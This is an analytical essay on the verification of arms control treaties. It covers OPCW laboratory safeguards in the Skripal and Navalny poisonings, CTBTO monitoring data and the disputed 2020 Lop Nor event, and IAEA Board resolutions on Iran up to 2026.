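One case suggests that scientists from rival governments can still reach an inconvenient conclusion. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they came from contaminated centrifuge parts supplied from abroad. Pakistan later provided parts for comparison, and in 2005 the agency concluded that most of the particles probably came from foreign equipment. The Washington Post reported that August that experts from the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Russia had reviewed the data. American scientists thus helped clear Iran of one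 suspicion just before the US government persuaded the Board to find it in non-compliance on other grounds.

### Mistakes and lies

Control samples can expose a laboratory that falsifies results only if it can't tell which vial is the real sample. Suppose a laboratory receives one sample containing sarin, one blank and one control spiked with sarin. To hide the attack, it must report the real sample as clean. If it can't tell the two sarin vials apart, it has a 50 percent chance of choosing the control and exposing itself. If the control contains some other chemical, the laboratory knows which result to falsify. Even when both vials contain sarin, the laboratory may recognise the real sample, because sarin from the field often contains impurities and breakdown products that a fresh control lacks.

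Using a second laboratory is a better protection, because the secretariat splits the sample before either laboratory receives it. If one laboratory adds sarin to its portion or leaves it out of its report, its results will contradict the other's. Both would have to falsify their results in the same way, and neither is supposed to know the other's identity.

But allied governments might find out. If the OPCW drew two laboratories at random from the 25 with adequate marks, both would be in NATO countries, Australia or South Korea 35 percent of the time, and both would be in Russia, China or Iran 3 percent of the time. The director-general can make collusion much less likely by pairing laboratories from rival states instead of drawing at random.

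| Safeguard | Against a careless laboratory | Against a dishonest laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency tests | Strong | Almost none |
| Blank and spiked controls | Strong | Weak if it can recognize them |
| Code numbers | Little effect | Useful until it guesses where the sample came from |
| Second laboratory | Strong | Strong unless both collude |
| Portions kept for a retest | Strong | Strong if an independent laboratory does the retest |

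Of these safeguards, only a portion kept by someone else protects against tampering before the sample is split. If somebody adds sarin to a sample on the way to The Hague, two honest laboratories will both find it. A dishonest secretariat can also misreport what the laboratories found. The inspected state has the right to keep a portion, but that state is sometimes the accuser.

### Salisbury and the BZ claim

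In 2018, Britain accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury. At Britain's request, OPCW experts took blood from the victims, collected environmental samples, and took portions of samples that British authorities had gathered. OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) says that four designated laboratories analysed the samples. Their results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and the secretariat sent its report to every member at Britain's request.

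On 14 April Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, publicly named the Swiss laboratory at Spiez as one of the four and said it had found BZ, a drug that causes delirium, and a precursor of BZ. He acknowledged that Spiez had also found A-234, one of the Novichok agents. According to RFE/RL, he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent in Skripal* reported that he also said NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals, while the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it.

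The OPCW answered on 18 April. Marc-Michael Blum, who headed its laboratory and had led the team in Britain, told the Executive Council that his staff had put the precursor, known as 3Q, in a control sample and that it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two of the laboratories had found and reported the 3Q, as they were meant to. TASS reported his explanation.

Blum's account fits how the system works. Spiez did not know which vial was the control, so a genuine Spiez report would have listed 3Q without its source. Lavrov may have misunderstood an accurate document, although his claim that the laboratory had found BZ itself went beyond what the OPCW described.

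The secretariat's list of codes showed that the 3Q was in the vial to which OPCW chemists had added it, which settles the matter for anyone who trusts the secretariat's records. But only the secretariat held that list, so a government that distrusted it could suspect it of relabelling a real sample as a control once BZ became embarrassing. Further statements from the laboratories could not have disproved this, because they didn't know which vial was which. The OPCW could have removed the doubt by giving several governments, including Russia's, a sealed copy of the list before it sent out the vials.

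The medical evidence makes BZ a very poor explanation, even for someone who has doubts about the list. BZ blocks the receptors that nerve agents overstimulate, so the two have largely opposite effects. Doctors in Salisbury treated the victims for nerve-agent poisoning, and designated laboratories found signs of the nerve agent in their blood. The evidence still relies on a British hospital and on blood that the OPCW took in Britain. Russia had asked Britain for samples and hadn't received any, so it couldn't run its own analysis.

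Secrecy made the claim harder to rebut. Andreas Bucher, a Spiez spokesman, told Russian media that a contract with the OPCW prevented the laboratory from confirming or denying anything, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The OPCW had refused a Russian request to name the laboratories, with good reason. In October 2018 the Dutch government disclosed that in April it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. The officers had planned to travel on to Spiez.

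### Navalny's samples, 2020 and 2026

In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and an air ambulance later took him to Berlin. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed it. These laboratories did the analyses for governments already critical of Russia. Germany then asked the OPCW for help. OPCW experts took their own samples of Navalny's blood and urine in the hospital and sent them to two designated laboratories.

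In October the OPCW reported that Navalny had been exposed to a nerve agent that was not on the convention's lists but was similar in structure to the Novichok agents members had added the year before. Russia said its doctors in Omsk had found no poison. The OPCW's samples could not show where Navalny had encountered the agent or who had given it to him, but governments no longer had to rely on the German laboratory alone for evidence that it was in his body.

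Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that samples from him contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The finding came from the five governments rather than the OPCW. The Swedish government's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) credits "national laboratories", and the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) calls it the conclusion "of our Governments". The five reported Russia to the OPCW, which had no immediate comment, according to AP.

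All five countries have OPCW-designated laboratories, so their chemists may well have been the same ones who analyse samples for the OPCW. But when they work for their own governments, the OPCW doesn't split the sample, add controls or choose the second laboratory. It is also unclear how the samples got from Navalny's body to the laboratories, though according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed with* (2026), someone smuggled them out of Russia. If the laboratories all tested portions of the same material, their agreement makes a laboratory error unlikely, but someone could still have contaminated or replaced the material earlier.

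The five governments said that the analyses "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine, but they were more careful about the cause of Navalny's death, calling poisoning only "highly likely". Their remark that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia adds little, because chemists have known how to synthesize it since the 1990s. Their stronger point is that Navalny was a prisoner, so the Russian state controlled who could reach him. Russia also controlled the body and could have let outside experts examine it. Instead, its officials dismissed the announcement as "necro-propaganda" without identifying any error in the analysis.

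### A network for biotoxins

Epibatidine is a small molecule, so laboratories can look for it with much the same instruments they use for nerve agents. Many other biotoxins, which are poisons made by living things, are large proteins that need different methods. One of these is ricin, which comes from castor beans and which the convention lists by name. The OPCW ran seven exercises and a trial test on biotoxins between 2016 and 2024, but had not yet set up an official proficiency test.

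The OPCW ran a second trial, on ricin, from August 2025 to March 2026. According to the OPCW (2026), 23 states nominated 31 laboratories. Of the 26 that completed the test as regular participants, 21 earned an A, three a B and two a D. The two that did worst found ricin in fewer than half of the samples that contained it. No laboratory reported a toxin that was absent from the samples.

In October 2026 the secretariat put a draft decision to the Executive Council to establish a network of laboratories for biotoxin analysis. Britain supported it, arguing in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* that the network would help the OPCW identify a toxin and support attribution. The next month, Britain noted in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the Council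 had backed a decision on biotoxin analysis by consensus. The added capacity might one day help in a case like Navalny's, though laboratories alone would not have solved the problem in his case, because OPCW experts had not collected the samples.

The new network could also include regions that the existing one leaves out. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a 14 October 2026 invitation for African members to apply for a research fellowship in biotoxin analysis at the OPCW's own centre.

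In the ricin trial, unlike in the established tests, the OPCW's laboratory prepared the samples and marked the results without help from members, so no participating laboratory had the answers in advance. If the OPCW hands that work to members' laboratories when the test becomes official, it will gain expertise and save staff time, but some governments will again be testing their rivals' laboratories.

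## The test-ban organization and its data, 1996 to 2026

The CTBTO sends the readings from its monitoring stations to every signatory, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. At the OPCW, by contrast, governments depend on the secretariat's account of laboratory results. In February 2026 the United States cited a reading from a CTBTO station when it accused China of a secret test. The CTBTO could not send inspectors to check because its treaty has not entered into force.

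### Forty-four states with a veto

*30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, recounts that the Geneva talks ended on 9 August 1996 without the consensus they required, and that the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September. India had blocked agreement, partly because of the rule that the treaty can enter into force only after 44 specific states ratify it. Those states all took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear powers had insisted on the rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

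Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, has proposed that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, AP reported. Even then, the treaty would need ratification by six more states, including North Korea and Israel.

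Until the treaty takes effect, signatories have a weaker obligation, which is not to defeat its object or purpose. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) cites a joint statement of September 2016 in which the Security Council's five permanent members said that a nuclear test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty".

The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in 1996 to build the verification system before the treaty entered into force. It can install stations, run the data centre in Vienna provisionally and train inspectors. In November 2026 Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia. They played the inspectors, the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection. A real inspection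 would require the treaty to be in force and the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council, which does not yet exist.

### Who sees the data and who judges it

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the data centre turns ground movements into a list of events. For each station, software compares the strength of the signal over a short period with its strength over a longer one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. It then searches for a place, time and magnitude that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts review the list and publish a corrected bulletin. About 60 percent of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and the analysts find the rest.

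Signatories receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletin. The treaty's protocol also lets the data centre filter out events that look natural.

Leaving the final judgement to states gives governments less reason to pressure the secretariat, which issues no verdict. It also makes tampering easier to detect. If the staff left an event out of the bulletin, any government with competent seismologists could find it in the raw recordings. In the Salisbury case, by contrast, only the OPCW secretariat held the list showing which samples were controls.

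Nobody can give an authoritative answer when governments disagree about what the data show. States without seismologists have to rely on the analysis of a government they trust, which may be the accuser. The public sees even less, because the organization shares its data only with signatories and, under contract, with some researchers.

That restriction caused problems after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant in March 2011. CTBTO stations detected radioactive material from the plant within days. The secretariat sent the readings to the signatories but had no authority to publish them, and diplomats passed some of the information to journalists. About a week passed before the organization began sharing data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization. Governments had already made one exception to the rules, for tsunami warning centres, after the Indian Ocean disaster of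 2004. Confidentiality makes sense for ambiguous evidence about a possible test, but it served little purpose after Fukushima because Japan had announced the accident itself.

### Stations that fell silent

Each country operates the International Monitoring System (IMS) stations on its own territory, so it can also stop them from sending data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian missile range on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) places the accident during the recovery of a Burevestnik. The explosion released radioactive material that the IMS might detect, although it was not a nuclear test.

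According to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times, the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting about 48 hours after the explosion. Lassina Zerbo, who then led the CTBTO, published a simulation in which the plume reached those stations on 10 and 11 August. Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped transmitting on 13 August, the day the simulated plume reached Zalesovo.

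Russian officials blamed communication and network problems, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) notes that Russia's Defence Ministry both operated the stations and conducted the missile test.

A guest post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), questioned whether so many detectors could have failed by chance. If each station has an outage once every 100 days on average, the chance that two particular stations both fail in a given two-day period is about 1 in 2,500. This estimate assumes that the failures are independent, but stations that share a network can fail together.

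The outage at Bilibino is evidence for a shared fault, because the station is in far eastern Siberia, outside the area of the simulated plume. The outage at Peleduy, another Siberian station, is also evidence for a shared fault. RFE/RL quoted a message from Zerbo saying that Peleduy had been offline too. But a shared fault does not easily explain why the western stations stopped sending data just as the plume was due, or why Zalesovo stopped on the day the plume was due there. A deliberate shutdown is more likely, perhaps with extra stations included to disguise the pattern. But the 2026 paper on the missile goes too far in treating a deliberate shutdown as an established fact.

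Zerbo reported that Peleduy and Bilibino were back online and sending their missing data. The value of that data depends on what had stopped. A radionuclide station draws air through a filter for a day, leaves the filter for another day while short-lived natural radioactivity decays, and then measures what remains. The filters would still hold the evidence if only the communications had failed, but not if someone had switched off the pump, because the station would not have sampled the air that passed in the meantime.

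Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher quoted in Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019), thought the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. This is true of a nuclear explosion large enough to register on many stations, but not of small events. According to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021), only two IMS stations could detect almost all of the tremors at North Korea's test site, most of them below magnitude 3.

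Russia had broken no binding rule. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data from the stations was voluntary, which was correct because the treaty was not in force.

According to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, the US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking data from its stations. A CTBTO spokeswoman told Reuters at the time that transmissions had stopped in 2018 but had continued without interruption since August 2019. The complaint was therefore accurate about the past, but transmissions had resumed ten months before the alleged test of June 2020. Iran sent data from a seismic station near Tehran on a trial basis and stopped in 2007. That makes small events in Iran harder to detect, although stations in neighbouring countries still record larger ones.

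### The American claim about Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

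On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event occurred at 09:18 GMT near China's test site at Lop Nor, with a magnitude of 2.75. PS23, an IMS station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away, recorded the signal, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw would not estimate the explosion's size or say whether Washington had other intelligence.

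China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. The timing gives some support to the claim of a pretext, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before he accused China. But the State Department had been raising concerns about Lop Nor since 2019, and the intelligence could still be accurate even if the United States published it for a political purpose.

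Floyd responded to DiNanno's speech the same day in a statement issued by the CTBTO (2026). He said that the IMS had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. In a second CTBTO statement, published on 17 February, he disclosed that the IMS had recorded two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. He explained that the system could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were "far below that level", and that their cause could not be assessed with confidence from this data alone.

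The first statement was too reassuring, because a small explosion remains possible if the cause of the two events is unknown. A reader would probably have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing of interest. Rodgers and Bermudez quoted it in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* to support their own search of public databases, which had found no seismic events at the site. The first statement also came close to making a judgement that the treaty leaves to states. Floyd may simply have been answering questions about tests "in the hundreds of tonnes" before he knew which signal the Americans had in mind.

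Nothing suggests that a government pressed Floyd to change his account. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, met him on 17 February and called the American accusation baseless, according to RIA Novosti. The statement issued that day nevertheless confirmed that the IMS had recorded something at the time Yeaw gave.

### How large an explosion?

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude. The American seismologist John Murphy published formulas that are still in wide use. For hard rock in a geologically stable region, where *m* is the magnitude and *W* the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT, his formula is

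*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *W*

For the Nevada test site, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, it is

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *W*

For a magnitude of 2.75, the first formula gives log₁₀ *W* = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, a yield of about 5 tonnes. The second gives about 36 tonnes. If China muffled the blast, its true yield would be the estimate multiplied by the decoupling factor. The US National Academies, in a 2012 report cited by Liang, put the highest recorded factor at 70, in a salt dome, and expected 20 to 40 in rock. Kitov gives about 5 to 10 for long cavities similar to tunnels.

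| Where the explosion took place | Yield by the stable-region formula | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock, no cavity | 5 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity (factor 5 to 10) | 27 to 54 tonnes | 180 to 360 tonnes |
| Large cavity in rock (20 to 40) | 110 to 220 tonnes | 720 to 1,440 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt (70) | 380 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |

Ben Dando heads seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests. He gave Brumfiel similar estimates of tens of tons without a cavity, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one.

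These numbers are rough, because Murphy derived his formulas from much larger explosions. The magnitude is also uncertain. The CTBTO's bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, a magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38 GMT, far from the test site. The US Geological Survey gave 4.1 for what was almost certainly the same tremor. A difference of that size doubles the yield in the first formula.

The formulas help explain the CTBTO's threshold. An explosion of 500 tonnes would have a magnitude of about 4.2 in stable rock and 3.7 in Nevada. Kitov estimates that the bulletin includes all events in this part of China down to about magnitude 4. North Korea's first test, in 2006, registered magnitude 4.08, so its waves were about 20 times larger than those of the Lop Nor event. A muffled explosion of well over 500 tonnes could stay below the threshold.

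By Kitov's figures, muffling a one-kiloton explosion would require a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, which would mean digging out some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. A 200-tonne explosion would require about a fifth of that. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but China could have dug earlier or elsewhere at the site. They also consider the area suited to decoupling because it contains a salt lake. Liang notes, however, that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, so the factor of 70 probably does not apply.

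### Why the recordings cannot settle the cause

NORSAR found that the Lop Nor signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves. This fits an explosion, which pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves. Rock sliding along a fault in an earthquake usually produces strong shear waves, but they are weaker in some directions, and a single station may lie in one of those directions. Seismologists normally correct for this by comparing stations on different sides of the event, but NORSAR had one good recording and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

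Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov searched the IMS recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 again for signals resembling those of known past events. He found 30 possible events where the bulletin listed one. Most occurred during the working day, which suggests mining. At that rate the region would have about 3,650 a year. If one in a hundred looked like an explosion in one station's data, that would be about 36 false suspects a year. Analysts had not reviewed Kitov's events, so some may not be real. He also knew only the date of the alleged test, not the time, so his study did not examine the signal at 09:18 in particular.

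Yeaw's theory of a single explosion leaves one of the two events unexplained. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* (2026) reproduces part of a *Science* article, which says that an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two closely spaced jolts, as can earthquakes. A collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, but the CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. If accurate, those positions would rule out a collapse. With such weak signals, however, they could be wrong by tens of kilometres, and NORSAR warned that it could not fix the location precisely.

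Larger events at Lop Nor are easier to identify. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. They had recordings from central Asia and from as far away as Alaska. The waves from the 2020 event were about a hundred times weaker.

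Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin argued that recordings of past tests might let the IMS detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites. But in Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the system may be unable to tell a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Radioactive gas would show that the explosion was nuclear, and Kitov expects some to escape through cracks in hard rock. But the Americans based their public case on the seismic recording.

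Inspectors could look for traces of gas and for the cavity, but even they would have had difficulty here. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction, so one inspection could not cover both of the CTBTO's estimated positions. Radioactive xenon, the most useful gas, largely disappears within weeks. The accusation came nearly six years after the event, so inspectors would probably have to find the cavity and drill into it.

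Governments also dispute what counts as a test. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty leaves the term undefined. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) insisted that all signatories understand the treaty to ban any nuclear explosion, whatever its yield. The dispute matters for experiments that barely start a chain reaction, but an explosion equal to five tonnes of TNT would violate the treaty under either reading. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, and Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the Chinese, American and Russian sites at Lop Nor, Nevada and Novaya Zemlya. Both ideas could go ahead without the treaty being in force, but they would need China's consent.

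### Paying for a treaty that is not in force

All signatories owe assessed contributions to the CTBTO, whether or not they have ratified, so the United States helps pay for a treaty that its Senate rejected. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying to prepare for inspections but kept funding the monitoring stations. It could do this without leaving the organization, and it continued to receive the data.

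Under the commission's founding resolution, a signatory loses its vote if it does not pay its bill within 365 days of receiving it. That is stricter than the two-year limit at the IAEA and the OPCW. The penalty is still light because the commission normally decides by consensus.

A signatory could also leave easily. The treaty's withdrawal clause, which requires six months' notice and an explanation, does not yet apply. A signatory could notify the United Nations that it no longer intended to ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. Doing so would end the signatory's obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

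Russia revoked its ratification but kept its signature, and Floyd told Kommersant that Russia still sends data. It hosts 32 of the network's 337 planned facilities, so other members have good reason to keep it involved. In return, Russia receives data from stations in the United States and other rival countries. Small states gain even more, since most have no other source of information about nuclear tests. The same data also improves tsunami warnings and earthquake research.

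The organization's weakness also makes it easier for governments to stay. A signatory that distrusts its rivals does not have to admit inspectors or accept a verdict from the organization, and it can interrupt the data from its own stations, though not from its neighbours'. China had no control over the station in Kazakhstan that recorded the Lop Nor signal, and leaving the organization would not give it any.

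## The IAEA's Board and Iran, 2020 to 2026

IAEA inspections, unlike monitoring from stations in neighbouring countries, depend on a government letting inspectors into its nuclear plants. Iran has kept them out of the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Israel attacked one day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and Iran has accused the agency of giving political cover to the war.

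### Nine resolutions

In December 2015 the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work as part of Iran's nuclear deal with six world powers. The IAEA lists no other resolutions on Iran until June 2020. The Board has adopted nine since then.

| Date | Demand or decision | For | Against | Abstained | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2020 | Cooperate fully, after Iran denied access to two locations | 25 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
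| 8 June 2022 | Cooperate with the investigation of three undeclared sites | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 November 2022 | Explain the uranium traces urgently | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 June 2024 | Carry out the November 2022 demands | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 21 November 2024 | Cooperate; secretariat to write a full assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance found; report to the Security Council postponed | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
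| 20 November 2025 | Account for enriched uranium and give access | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Same demand, recalling the non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Director General to report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Accounts of the Board's November 2026 session describe rival statements about access but no tenth resolution.

Russia and China voted against all nine resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in November 2024 and June 2025. After Burkina Faso's term on the Board ended, Niger cast the third vote against. Niger had been one of seven members that abstained in June 2020, according to SpaceWar. Three years after that abstention, a military coup turned its government away from France and towards Russia.

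Support for the Board's resolutions on Iran fell from 30 votes in June 2022 to 20 in June 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for Iran's 'unambiguous' cooperation*. Rotation may explain much of the fall, because all 22 elected seats changed hands between those votes. But at least one government, South Africa, which has a designated seat, changed its vote without leaving the Board. It must have voted in favour in June 2022, since all 35 members voted and Axios' *IAEA board passes resolution criticizing Iran* (2022) lists only India, Pakistan and Libya as abstaining. It abstained that November, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Rebukes Iran*. India, which had voted with the United States in 2005 and 2006, abstained in all three votes from 2020 to 2022.

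The later recovery came from governments changing their votes, not from rotation of Board seats. Elected seats change only at the General Conference each September, and the 2026 conference met after the Board's vote of 9 September, so the same 35 states voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Support rose from 19 to 23, which means that at least four governments that had not voted in favour before now did so. They did this while Iran was at war, and after a year in which inspectors could not check its enriched uranium. The rise makes it unlikely that the Western sponsors had lost their support on the Board because of the bombing.

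### Uranium particles, then no access

The secretariat made two separate findings about Iran, which governments have often conflated. The first concerned material that Iran had never declared. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places not on Iran's list of nuclear sites, and from 2019 they asked where the particles came from. In November 2024 the Board asked for "a comprehensive and updated assessment" of these questions, according to DW.

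The secretariat delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025. According to the Board's resolution of 12 June, it concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The locations had belonged to a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it moved them somewhere the agency could not trace. The agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

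Intelligence also played a part. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had named Turquzabad in a speech to the United Nations in 2018. In 2020 Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that the agency had "no clear rules" for using information from other states, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran*. But inspectors can use a tip only to decide where to look, and the particles came from the agency's own samples.

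The second finding concerned uranium that Iran had declared and that inspectors had regularly checked until June 2025. The agency lost track of it after the bombing. In mid-2026 the secretariat told members that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026).

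Governments disagree about how far Iran has restricted inspectors' access. The resolution's sponsors told the Board in September 2026 that Iran had given no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. In November, Iran, China and Russia said that Iran had authorized every inspection scheduled that year at the Bushehr power reactor, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, published by Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar. Both statements could be true if no Bushehr inspection was scheduled that summer.

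### When the Board found non-compliance

The texts of the resolutions show that the Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025 because of the unexplained uranium. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the same date and reason. The Arms Control Association wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

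Paragraph 3 of IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material constitute non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. Paragraph 6 postpones the decision on when to report to the Security Council and what to include. The paragraph corresponding to paragraph 3 in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) only "recalls" that those failures constitute non-compliance.

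The date matters because a finding made in June 2026 might have punished Iran for the consequences of being bombed. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the referral had no basis because Iran "has not been in non-compliance" and the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). He is wrong about the original finding, which was made before the attacks and did not depend on access to the bombed sites.

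He has a better point about the referral. The June 2026 resolution listed inspectors' lack of access since the war among Iran's failures to remedy its non-compliance, and the sponsors relied heavily on it in September. The case was legally based on the old uranium, but it was urgent because of the uranium that inspectors lost track of after the strikes.

### Did the agency give cover for war?

The Board voted 19 to 3 on 12 June 2025. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment site and upgrade its centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported. Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran then passed a law that, according to IAEA (2025), suspended cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The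 agency withdrew its remaining inspectors in early July.

Before the June 2026 vote, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the governments on the Board. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, he said American and Israeli attacks had followed the 2025 resolution within 24 hours, and asked whether the agency was again being used as political cover. Israel did attack within 24 hours, but the United States attacked ten days after the 2025 vote.

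The sequence has not recurred. A second war began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), 100 days after the Board's most recent resolution. The secretariat reports on Iran every quarter, so an attack on almost any date would come within about three months of a critical report.

The date of the first attack has other explanations. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned to strike in April 2025. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to accept a new nuclear deal, and by his count the deadline expired on the day of the Board's vote.

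Grossi told CNN on 17 June 2025 that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a nuclear weapon, and that the contents of the May report were not new. Both statements fit the record. The Board had been asking about the same uranium traces for years, and neither the assessment, as the Board summarized it, nor the resolution alleged that Iran was making a bomb at the time. An agency trying to justify an attack would probably not have volunteered, while the attack was under way, that it lacked evidence of a weapons effort.

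The case against some of the Board's members is stronger. Trump told Reuters that he had known about the Israeli attack in advance. The United States had helped draft the resolution, so it may have asked other governments to condemn Iran while expecting an attack on it. When Netanyahu announced the operation, he cited Iran's large stock of enriched uranium, which the public knew about mainly from the agency's reports. This shows that the attackers found the agency's work useful, but it does not show that the secretariat wrote its report to help them.

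Iran's more practical fear about future inspections is that the United States can see inspectors' information and might use it to choose targets, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. Iran has published no proof that inspectors' information guided the strikes. But in a November 2025 resolution, the IAEA's Board asked the Director General to report the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. His reports go to the Board, where the United States has a seat. An accurate list of locations is essential for safeguards and would also help someone plan an air strike.

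### What the Board's resolutions leave out

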